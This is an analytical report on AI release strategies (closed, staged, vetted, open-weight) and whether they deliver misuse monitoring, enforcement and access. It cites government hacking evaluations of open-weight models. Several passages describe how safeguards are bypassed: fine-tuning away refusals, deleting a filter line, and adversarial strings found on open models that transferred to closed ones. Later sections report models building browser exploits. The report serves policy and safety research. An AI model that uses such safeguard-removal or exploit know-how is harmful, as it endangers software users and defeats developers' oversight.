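# Do closed, open and intermediate releases of AI models deliver the monitoring, enforcement and access expected of them?

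## Release options and what each is expected to achieve

When developers release an AI model, they decide which parts of the system to make available, and to whom. Some keep the model on machines they control and sell the use of it. Others put the trained model on the internet, where anyone can take a copy. There are many options in between, such as admitting only customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. People expect different benefits from these choices, which may not deliver them. If a developer keeps control of its model, people expect it to be able to watch for abuse and cut off the abusers. Giving the model away is expected to help the developer reach researchers and small companies that paid services neglect.

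### Weights, serving and APIs

A current AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program that combines them with an input produces useful output. Producing the weights of a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion weights according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. At two bytes each, they would fill about 1.5 terabytes. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training, and it can stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

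A file of model weights does nothing by itself. Serving a model means loading its weights into suitable hardware, usually graphics processors in a data centre, and keeping it running to answer requests. This can be done by the developer, a user with enough equipment, or a hosted inference provider, which is a company that runs other people's open-weight models on its own hardware and sells access to them.

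An application programming interface, or API, is the usual way to connect a served model to other software. A customer's program sends a request over the internet with a key that identifies the account, and the provider's machines return the model's output. The customer has no access to the weights. Much of the case for closed release is that every request passes through the provider's hardware, so the provider can log requests, filter them, limit their number or cancel the key.

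The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, whether or not outsiders can use the model through a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and that some attach restrictive licences. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3*, an article in the German trade press, that GLM-5.3 does not carry the permissive MIT licence common in open-source software.

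### Six levels of release

The terms "open" and "closed" leave out most of the release choices developers make. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download. More open releases are generally expected to make auditing and outside research easier and control harder.

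Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed model, and the public may not know that it exists. For example, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes heavy use of a model it calls "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Such a model can still matter to outsiders. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Only the developer can study a fully closed model, so everyone else has to rely on the developer's account of what it can do.

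In a staged release, the developer makes the model available in steps and uses the time between them to look for harm, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026 with a warning about the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai planned to hold the weights back for two weeks of testing and strengthening, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. The weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August.

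Hosted access lets people use a model only through an application that the provider runs, where they can do little besides enter inputs and receive outputs. Bengio and colleagues give the image generator Midjourney v7 as an example. API access lets outsiders build the model into their own products and test it more systematically, and here their example is Anthropic's Claude 4. Some developers also let customers fine-tune through the API, as OpenAI does with GPT-5. Solaiman considers this level of access favourable for supervised research, since the provider can still track users and limit how much they generate.

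At the downloadable level, users get the weights, but the developer withholds other components, typically the training data. GLM-5.3 is now at this level. Solaiman expects downloadable releases to allow better research but weaker control, because the developer can hardly trace misuse and users can switch off safety filters. A fully open release adds the remaining components. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, whose release page includes the code and data behind its results.

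GLM-5.3 appears twice in this list because staging is a route between levels more than a level of its own. Bengio and colleagues leave it out of their version of the gradient, which splits API access and downloading into finer grades. Solaiman also treats gating, or restricting who gets access, as a separate choice, so a developer can offer hosted, API or downloadable access to everybody or only to people it has selected. Vetted access is one kind of gating. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Anthropic allows only vetted organisations to use Mythos, a version of its Claude Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Gating is weaker for downloads, because a researcher who has the file can pass it to a colleague.

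Intermediate release comprises staged release, vetted access and gated download. An ordinary commercial API is in the middle of Solaiman's gradient but does not belong to this group, because the developer keeps the weights and any eligible customer can sign up. A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

### Available and accessible

A level on the gradient describes what a developer has permitted, but not whether anyone can use it. Solaiman and colleagues call a component available if the developer has released it, and accessible if people have the practical means to use it. They break accessibility down along three axes.

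Resourcing covers hardware, electricity, storage and the price per request. Technical usability covers the interface, the API, the skill a user needs, the licence, and restrictions by age or country. Utility covers whether the model is useful to a particular person, which depends on the languages it handles, the length of text it accepts, whether it reads images, and how well the developer has documented it.

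To show how the axes apply, Solaiman and colleagues compared the two open-weight and two closed models that scored highest on a Stanford leaderboard in early 2025. They found the largest differences in resourcing. Running either open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek v3, took at least eight data-centre processors, while the providers of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the computing for their customers. The four were similar in usability, since each had a chat interface, an API from the developer or a third party, some means of fine-tuning, and a customised licence. On utility, the clearest difference between open and closed was that only the two closed models accepted images. Language coverage varied widely even between the open-weight models, with eight languages listed in Llama's documentation and about seventy in DeepSeek's. These entries come mostly from the developers'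 own documents, so they record which features and languages a model is said to support, not how well it handles them. The models are also old by now, but it is still true that being able to download a model does not mean being able to use it.

Solaiman's (2025) talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* contrasts ChatGPT, which is closed but extremely accessible, with Llama 3 405B, which can be downloaded but is too expensive for many people to run. A man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT to work on his plan. Making a model easier to use makes it easier for everyone, including abusers, and high costs shut out students as well as abusers.

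Solaiman and colleagues remark that some misuse may go unaddressed whether the developer publishes the weights or keeps them. Nobody can monitor a model that runs on a stranger's computer. A provider with an API can intervene, but its filters may not work, heavy traffic makes oversight expensive, and wrongly refused requests drive customers away. Competition also pushes providers to deploy faster and put fewer obstacles in users' way. Solaiman and colleagues reason from incentives and do not measure how much misuse goes unaddressed in either case.

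### Four claims and what would test them

Closed release is expected to let the provider see misuse, and the other expectations depend on this one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts open models, which are difficult to monitor, with closed APIs, where companies can track emerging threats. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also counts monitoring among the powers that closed developers keep. Misuse monitoring means examining how people use a model for signs of prohibited activity. Evidence that it works would be providers regularly finding abuse in their own traffic before a victim, the police or a journalist did, or their monitors flagging test accounts on which researchers imitated abusers. The claim would be weaker if outsiders kept discovering cases even though every request had passed through the provider's machines. It would also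 be weaker if providers could not review large volumes of past traffic, for instance because they had agreed to zero data retention contracts, under which they do not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them.

The number of accounts a provider bans says little about how much abuse it catches, because a provider that bans 1,000 abusers may have caught nearly all of them or one in a hundred. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, name the developer's loss of visibility as a risk of open weights, but they concede that closed providers also have only a narrow view of what happens downstream. For example, a provider can see a request for a persuasive letter in its traffic, but not who receives the letter.

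A provider may detect misuse without being able to stop it, so its power to stop misuse needs separate evidence. Enforcement ranges from refusing a request through warnings, suspensions and bans to police reports and lawsuits. It worked if a banned group gives up, loses months, or fails at what it was attempting. It didn't work if the group returns the next day under another name, moves to a different provider, or had already got what it wanted. Safeguards that users can bypass with prompts are also evidence against the provider's power to stop misuse, as are fine-tuning services that let a customer train the refusals out of a model the provider still hosts. Solaiman and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both mention the fine-tuning problem, though their concerns are rather different.

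Releasing a model's weights openly is expected to let far more people use and study it. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI and for Z.ai, which has an obvious interest in the matter, but the benefits they list are specific enough to check. Some research on a model's inner workings requires the weights. Organisations whose data must not leave the premises can run a model locally, and speakers of languages that large companies ignore can adapt one. Use and study need separate tests, since a model that a few hundred laboratories examine closely may have hardly any ordinary users. Evidence for the claim would include people who run such models because price, location or confidentiality left them no closed alternative, and published findings that nobody could have reached through an API. The claim would be weaker if open-weight models sat unused because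 people lack the hardware, or if their users were mostly the firms and countries that closed services already supply.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. The page for GLM-5.3 has shown 410,074 downloads in a month, but one company can download a file many times, and a hosted inference provider can serve thousands of customers from a single copy.

Tse and colleagues also argue that misuse of the largest open-weight models will be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because the models need so much computing power and skill. This argument deserves some suspicion. If it is right, the same barrier keeps out many of the people openness is supposed to help, so anyone who counts hardware costs as a safeguard must also count them against the benefits. Hosted inference providers lower the barrier by renting out computing power that individuals cannot afford, and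 a skilled team can lower it by publishing a modified copy that refuses fewer requests. Both make access easier for good and bad users alike.

Intermediate release is expected to widen access while keeping most of the control. Tse and colleagues write that staged release, vetted access and controlled downloads preserve many of the benefits of openness without the full risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers, with open access where it is safe and delay where it is not. The stated aim can also be narrower. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders, to give them a head start before attackers obtained similar models.

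The hope is that releasing a model to selected users keeps it under the developer's control while widening access. Control holds if those users do not leak the model and the developer can withdraw access from anyone who abuses it. It fails if the weights get out, as Stable Diffusion's did in 2022, twelve days after the image model's hosted launch. Access widens if the developer admits outsiders with a real need, but barely widens if it admits only its existing partners. A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix problems. If the last stage is a public download, the developer's control ends there. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

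### Compared with what?

These observations mean little without a baseline. The marginal effect of a release is how much it changes what people could already do without it. Suppose 40 of 100 novices complete a dangerous laboratory exercise with help from a new model. If 35 of 100 similar novices manage it with search engines, textbooks and older models, the release has added 5 successes per 100 novices, not 40. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way, but Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

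The benefits of a release and the effect of enforcement also depend on the available alternatives. An open-weight model adds little access for someone who already has a cheap, adequate closed service. Banning someone from a closed service achieves little if they can switch immediately to an equally capable open-weight model. How often they can do so depends on the capability lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The research institute Epoch AI has put this lag at six months to a year, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A ban may therefore deny a user the newest capabilities but not those that closed models already had a year earlier.

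The baseline also moves, because each release becomes part of what people can already do and the next one is measured from there. If ten releases in a row each add 3 in 100, no single one looks alarming, but the total has risen by 30 in 100. Bengio and colleagues raise this serious objection to relying on marginal risk alone, since a developer that compares its model only with last month's can justify nearly any release.

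The hardest choice is whether to include closed models in the baseline. An open release of equal ability gives abusers a great deal of new help if closed providers stop misuse, but much less if they mostly fail to, because abusers could already get that help from the closed models.

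## What theory predicts, and on what conditions

A provider that keeps its model's weights can stop an abuser only if it sees the use, recognises it as misuse and acts on it. The abuser must also be unable to return under another account or do the same job with another model. A failure at any of these points lets the abuser carry on, so a provider can do well on most of them and still stop few people.

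### Why hosting gives a provider control

A model's weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Withholding only part of the information works much less well. Researchers at Microsoft, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, published the model without the code needed to generate text from it. This could not block bad uses while allowing good ones, because users could do nothing with the model unless they found replacement code online, and then they could use it for anything.

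Shevlane's alternative, structured access, combines controls on use with controls on modification. Controls on use set who may do what with the model. For GPT-3, OpenAI treated extracting keywords as generally safe, prohibited spam, and judged social media posts case by case. Controls on modification stop users from escaping those rules by retraining the model or building a copy. Both kinds of control are possible on a user's own computer, but Shevlane considers them far stronger when the model stays on the provider's machines. The provider can then monitor and block requests, change the rules over time, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane's argument concerns what hosting makes possible, and a provider may still use these powers badly.

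### Multiplying the steps

Closed release prevents misuse only if each of several steps succeeds, so its benefit is the product of their success rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to misuse a closed model. The provider sees and recognises 600 of them (60%) and acts against 480 of those (80%). Of the 480, 144 (30%) cannot get back in, and 72 of those (half) have no other model that meets their needs. The provider has therefore stopped 72 people, or 7.2% (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.072).

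| Step | Invented value | People stopped if this step alone rises by 0.1 | People stopped if this step alone never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider sees and recognises the misuse | 0.6 | 84 | 120 |
| Provider acts | 0.8 | 81 | 90 |
| Abuser cannot return | 0.3 | 96 | 240 |
| No substitute will serve | 0.5 | 86 | 144 |

The same improvement helps most at the weakest step. With these numbers, perfect detection would raise the number of people stopped from 72 to 120, while preventing all returns instead would raise it to 240. The weakest step also limits the total. If only 30% of the people a provider acts against stay out, it cannot stop more than 300 of the 1,000, however well it performs the other steps.

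Each number has to describe the people who got through the previous step. Multiplying a detection rate from researchers' test accounts by the return rate of criminal gangs would give a meaningless answer. Averages also don't show who gets stopped. Suppose ten skilled groups among the 1,000 do half the damage, and each has a second account ready. The 72 who are stopped then all come from the other 990, and if those 990 each do the same amount of damage, the provider has prevented less than 4% of the total.

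A provider can fail to recognize misuse even when it reads every request. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of searching software for security flaws. A company checking its own product and an attacker looking for a way in may send the same request, so the provider has to judge intent from text that does not reveal it.

The product, 0.072, is the share of would-be abusers whom the provider stops for good, which is only part of the effect of keeping the model closed. It leaves out two benefits: some people never try because they know the provider may be watching, and others come back but lose weeks of work. It also leaves out the harm that abusers do before they are banned.

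### Substitutes and the value of delay

The last step weakens with time. If an equally capable open-weight model appears L months after a closed one, withholding the closed model's weights delays misuse by at most about L months, because anyone who can run the open model then no longer needs the closed one. Epoch AI estimates L at six months to a year, which would be the maximum delay for an abuser who needs the newest capabilities. Someone who wants to write fraudulent emails can probably use a much older open model, so withholding the weights would not delay them.

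The delay can also be shorter than L, because an abuser may steal the closed model's weights, buy access through a middleman, or train a copy on the model's outputs. A developer also cannot choose L by itself, because one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open, as *Beyond the Binary* observes.

Even a short delay may be worth having. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would lead to 20 successful attacks a month. An eight-month delay would prevent 160 of them, even if attacks reached the full rate in the ninth month. Software makers can use the time to fix flaws. A developer that keeps every new generation closed for a while also keeps abusers L months behind indefinitely, which matters if most of the damage comes from the newest abilities. A developer that waits can also still publish if it sees no harm after six months.

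Delaying adversaries is worth much less if it delays defenders too. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this possibility mathematically. While a developer withholds its weights, well-resourced adversaries and scattered defenders, such as the people who maintain free software, each look for a substitute. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The illustrative rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

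The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. Publishing the weights at the start would have guaranteed the group access, so e<sup>−λt</sup> is also how much publication adds to its chance of having the capability by then. After one year that is 0.39 for the adversaries and 0.50 for the defenders, so withholding has held the defenders back more. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. With λ at 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 0.82 for the adversaries and 0.22 for the defenders. For casual abusers, who have hardly any means of finding a substitute, publication adds almost 1.

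These figures show who gains access. Whether publication does more good than harm depends on what people then do with that access. In a simplified version of the model, publication becomes better than control once adversaries find substitutes fast enough. There is no such threshold if casual misuse is severe enough to make control better at any speed, or if the benefits of openness are large enough to make publication better at any speed.

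Commey also compared four policies in a fuller version of the model: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Commey assumes that the safeguards deter some casual misuse, even though skilled users can remove them. Across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages should not be read as probabilities. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the input ranges, and in 32.3% when Commey widened them. Commey considers the most important structural assumption to be the ranking of the policies' other benefits, such as privacy, competition and local control, which places open weights above controlled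 access from the outset.

### When a head start works

Giving defenders the model early seems to avoid the problem, since they get it at once and adversaries wait. In Commey's model it works only if the defenders have protection in place before the adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. If defenders deploy at rate μ and adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, the chance of success in a head start of τ years is

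μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>).

A one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time at Commey's illustrative rates of 2.5 for the defenders and 0.95 for the adversaries. With slow defenders (0.5) and fast adversaries (4), it succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would add almost nothing. The value of a head start is therefore hard to judge from its length without some idea of how fast each side moves.

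Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more optimistic. In their game, a developer first decides how many weeks a defender will have a new model before an attacker gets it. The two then race over the same software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait about nine weeks for every user to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is out. Because the defender has more to do, equal improvements do not help both sides equally. When both got each new model at the same time, moving from GPT-4o through three intermediate models to Claude Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly changed the defender's losses. Keeping a new model from everyone does not help the defender either, since both sides then stay a generation behind.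 For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the developer did best by giving the defender a 24-week head start, which brought the frequency of attacks back down to 0.27.

This result depends on the attacker having only the previous generation of model until the head start ends, which means that nobody leaks or steals the new model and no rival publishes one like it. The advantage would end as soon as the attacker got a comparable model. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work, whereas Commey accounts for outside substitutes and reaches a more guarded conclusion. The success rates are also uncertain, because Landolt and colleagues got them from a panel of five expert roles, all played by GPT-5.1. When they drew different rates at random, a head start remained the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of draws. This suggests that the result is fairly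 robust to errors in the rates, but it doesn't test the assumption about the attacker.

The game also assumes that the defender can use the time to prepare. Software makers can patch a flaw, but people have no comparable way to protect themselves in advance against fake pornographic images that show their faces.

### What a release adds

Publishing a model as capable as the closed one in the invented example would give a substitute to anyone able to run it. For those people, the last number in the product would fall to zero. Up to 72 abusers could then resume, joining the 928 whom the closed release never stopped. Kapoor and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that a closed release is safer without examining its defences.

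"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes six steps for estimating marginal risk. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second and third steps are to establish how much of the harm already happens without open models and what defences exist against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make things worse, judges how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

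Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models add considerable marginal risk of people making sexual images of others without consent. Photoshop and face-swapping programs had existed for years, and users of one bot on the messaging service Telegram had already generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models also let people fine-tune a model on a particular person and share it with others who have no technical skill. Platforms can remove the images and the fine-tuned models, but there is no realistic way to withdraw the open models themselves, because many run on a laptop or a phone.

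In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk from the automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same ones, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding at this with open models. But the judgment assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools. Since then, as Landolt and colleagues recount, the UK AI Security Institute has found that Claude Mythos Preview can complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish. The steps Kapoor and colleagues used to assess risk are still useful, but anyone relying on their 2024 verdict would have to repeat them.

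The framework is better at exposing gaps than at settling release decisions. Of seven earlier studies of misuse that Kapoor and colleagues checked, six had skipped or only partly covered some of the steps. Those six are insufficient to show an added risk, though not necessarily wrong. The framework does not weigh risk against benefit or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* also notes that analysts need a shared baseline before they can compare results, and that such baselines are hard to establish.

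Tse and colleagues decide how much testing an open-weight model needs by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing models. They call for the most testing when the model surpasses the best closed ones, less when it equals them, and little when it is far behind. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, since nobody can supervise its use. When an open-weight model only equals the best closed ones, the first rule supports leniency because comparable models already exist, but the second supports caution because control over the model is lost. Only evidence about how well the closed models' controls worked could settle which consideration matters more.

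### The case for withholding the most capable models

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should not publish some highly capable models, "at least not initially". They accept that open-source software has done far more good than harm, but say that AI models differ from ordinary software in ways that favour attackers.

When someone finds a flaw in ordinary free software, others can usually fix it and distribute the fix. The causes of bad behaviour in an AI model are harder to find and fix, and nobody can make users of downloaded weights install an improved version, which malicious users have reason to avoid. Removing safeguards can be very easy. Deleting one line of code disabled the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning takes more skill and data, but it can restore dangerous abilities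 that the developer trained out, or add new ones.

Publishing one model's weights can weaken the safeguards of other models. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to search for strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have. In the earlier product, an open release can therefore both lower a closed provider's success at refusing misuse and supply a substitute.

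Seger and colleagues do not think that the models of 2023 were capable enough to cause the most extreme harms. They recommend acting as though the next generation might be, because developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it, and released weights cannot be recalled. They want developers to try to get the benefits of openness in other ways first, through staged release, closer access for researchers and auditors, and public involvement in decisions about AI. They concede that these alternatives also have shortcomings.

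Kapoor and colleagues count Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks among the six incomplete analyses. The two papers disagree less than that suggests, because Kapoor and colleagues ask what the evidence shows about known harms, while Seger and colleagues ask what a developer should do before such evidence exists. The irreversibility of a release is a good reason for caution about unforeseen dangers, which the six steps leave out. It is a much weaker reason once another developer has published an equally capable model, because that release can't be undone either. The argument for withholding a model is therefore strongest while that model is clearly more capable than every open one.

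### Who holds the controls

A provider that can block criminals can also block competitors, critics and anyone else it dislikes. Kapoor and colleagues object that developers of closed models decide alone what behaviour is acceptable from systems that more and more people depend on. When the weights are open, others can decide differently what behaviour to allow.

Shevlane anticipated the objection and doubted that publishing a model spreads power in the way people suppose. Someone who downloads a model can use it freely but has no say in how others use it. A widely available tool also doesn't always help the weak most. If everybody could buy handcuffs, the police would still make the arrests, and employees cannot use workplace surveillance software on their boss. Shevlane would rather keep the controls but have someone other than the company make the decisions. Governments or civil society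 bodies could set the rules, or a shared organisation could host many developers' models and decide who may use them.

That is a fair answer in principle, but it depends on institutions outside the company. Until those institutions exist, the company makes the decisions, and it has its own interests. Commey points out that restriction protects subscription income whether or not it improves security, so a company may restrict more than is good for society. It may also open its models too much to undercut a competitor's product, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

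Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) analyze companies' incentives to open their AI models in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. In their analysis, one company builds a general model and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another company adapts the model to a particular use, and the two share the revenue. More openness makes adaptation cheaper but leaves the first company less to charge for, and its only compensation is a better reputation. In general, the better the model is before it is adapted, the more the first company prefers to close it, because it can sell access without anyone else's improvements.

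The result depends on the assumption that a company gains little from openness except reputation, so it does not apply to a company that opens a strong model to damage a rival or set an industry standard. Qiu and colleagues also assume, rather than derive, that the cost of running the model shifts from the developer to the user as openness increases, until the user pays all of it at full openness. If that is realistic, the companies that gain most from open weights are those that can afford to run them. The calculation leaves out safety risks, so it cannot show how open a dangerous model should be.

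Open weights may do little to spread power among model developers. The *International AI Safety Report* expects them to increase competition among companies that build applications, but says their effect on competition among model developers is uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will reduce the dominance of the few firms that supply chips and computing power.

### The missing numbers

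Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and nobody has measured. The first three are how long capable adversaries take to find an adequate substitute, how much the same search burdens defenders, and how long defenders then need to put protection in place. The next two are how many attackers could act only with an easy public release, and how much extra defensive work wider access would produce. The last is how often providers' controls block legitimate security work, and how long an exception takes.

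Calculating the enforcement product requires numbers that are just as hard to get. Ban counts do not show what share of abusers a provider recognises. The share who return is even harder to measure, because returning abusers the provider fails to recognise look like new customers.

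## Controlled tests of open-weight and closed models

Researchers can measure some quantities that theory doesn't settle without waiting for anyone to misuse a model. They can give an open-weight and a closed model the same tasks, or try to bypass both models' safeguards with the same methods, and compare the results. Most recent tests concern hacking, where success is fairly easy to check because an attack on a practice machine either works or fails.

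### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its first estimate of the capability lag. AISI tested two open-weight models that looked likely to lead the field, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and matched them with older closed models that had scored about the same. The lag, measured as the time between release dates, was 4 to 7 months. AISI's tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

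The estimate comes from two kinds of test. One uses narrow tasks that each call for a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI used 70 of these, at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest 8 need an expert with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at every level, though the expert result rests on only eight tasks. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

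A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Given 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

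The ranges probably give a longer lag because a model can have most of the skills an attack requires and still fail to combine them. Small differences in reliability also compound over a long attack. If one model succeeds at each step 95% of the time and another 90% of the time, and neither can retry, the first completes 32 steps in 19% of runs and the second in 3%. AISI's testers could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The testers treat the ranges as weaker evidence because they have fewer of them.

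The estimate of 4 to 7 months also understates V4-Pro's lag. On the range, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best closed models for hacking, so it was more than seven months behind the best closed models on this test.

The lag found by matching GLM-5.2 with a model from February describes the past and can't be used to predict when an open-weight model will equal Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Measuring from release dates also leaves out the time a developer had a closed model in-house before announcing it.

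Progress since then has been quick. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, a month after GLM-5.2, and AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

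These comparisons give every model the same number of tokens, but attackers are limited by money. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for $85, which may make up for some of its lower ability.

### The lag in other subjects

CAISI, which belongs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, looked at more than hacking. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff combined the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, using a method that examiners developed for comparing students who have sat different papers. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

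1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, and rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has a 91% chance (odds of ten to one). On this scale, GLM-5.2 was level overall with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In a separate calculation for hacking, it was level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The lag was therefore about six months overall and four in hacking, which agrees with AISI's result on narrow tasks.

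A single number for ability hides how much the gap varies between tasks. These are some of the scores that CAISI measured, in percent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in public software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
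| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The models are nearly level in science and mathematics, but they all score so close to the maximum that these tests could hardly show a gap. The gap is much wider on PortBench, an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote. Keeping a benchmark private avoids the risk that a model was trained on its questions or similar ones. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. A programmer with a large job would therefore lose more by choosing the open-weight model than a student who wants help with mathematics.

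### GLM-5.3 and working exploits

GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published at the end of August after a two-week delay, narrowed the gap with closed models in the most dangerous kind of hacking, building exploits. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to take control of a machine. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used ExploitBench to test the model on known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, did so in 56 (14%). If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. Mythos Preview dates from April, so the lag on this test was four to five months.

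A second test used 100 tasks based on open-source projects. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4% of them and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic interprets this as a threshold being crossed. GLM-5.3's four successes are too few to show that alone, because if it and GLM-5.2 were equally good, all four would still go to GLM-5.3 about 6% of the time. A less formal trial provides stronger evidence. A researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

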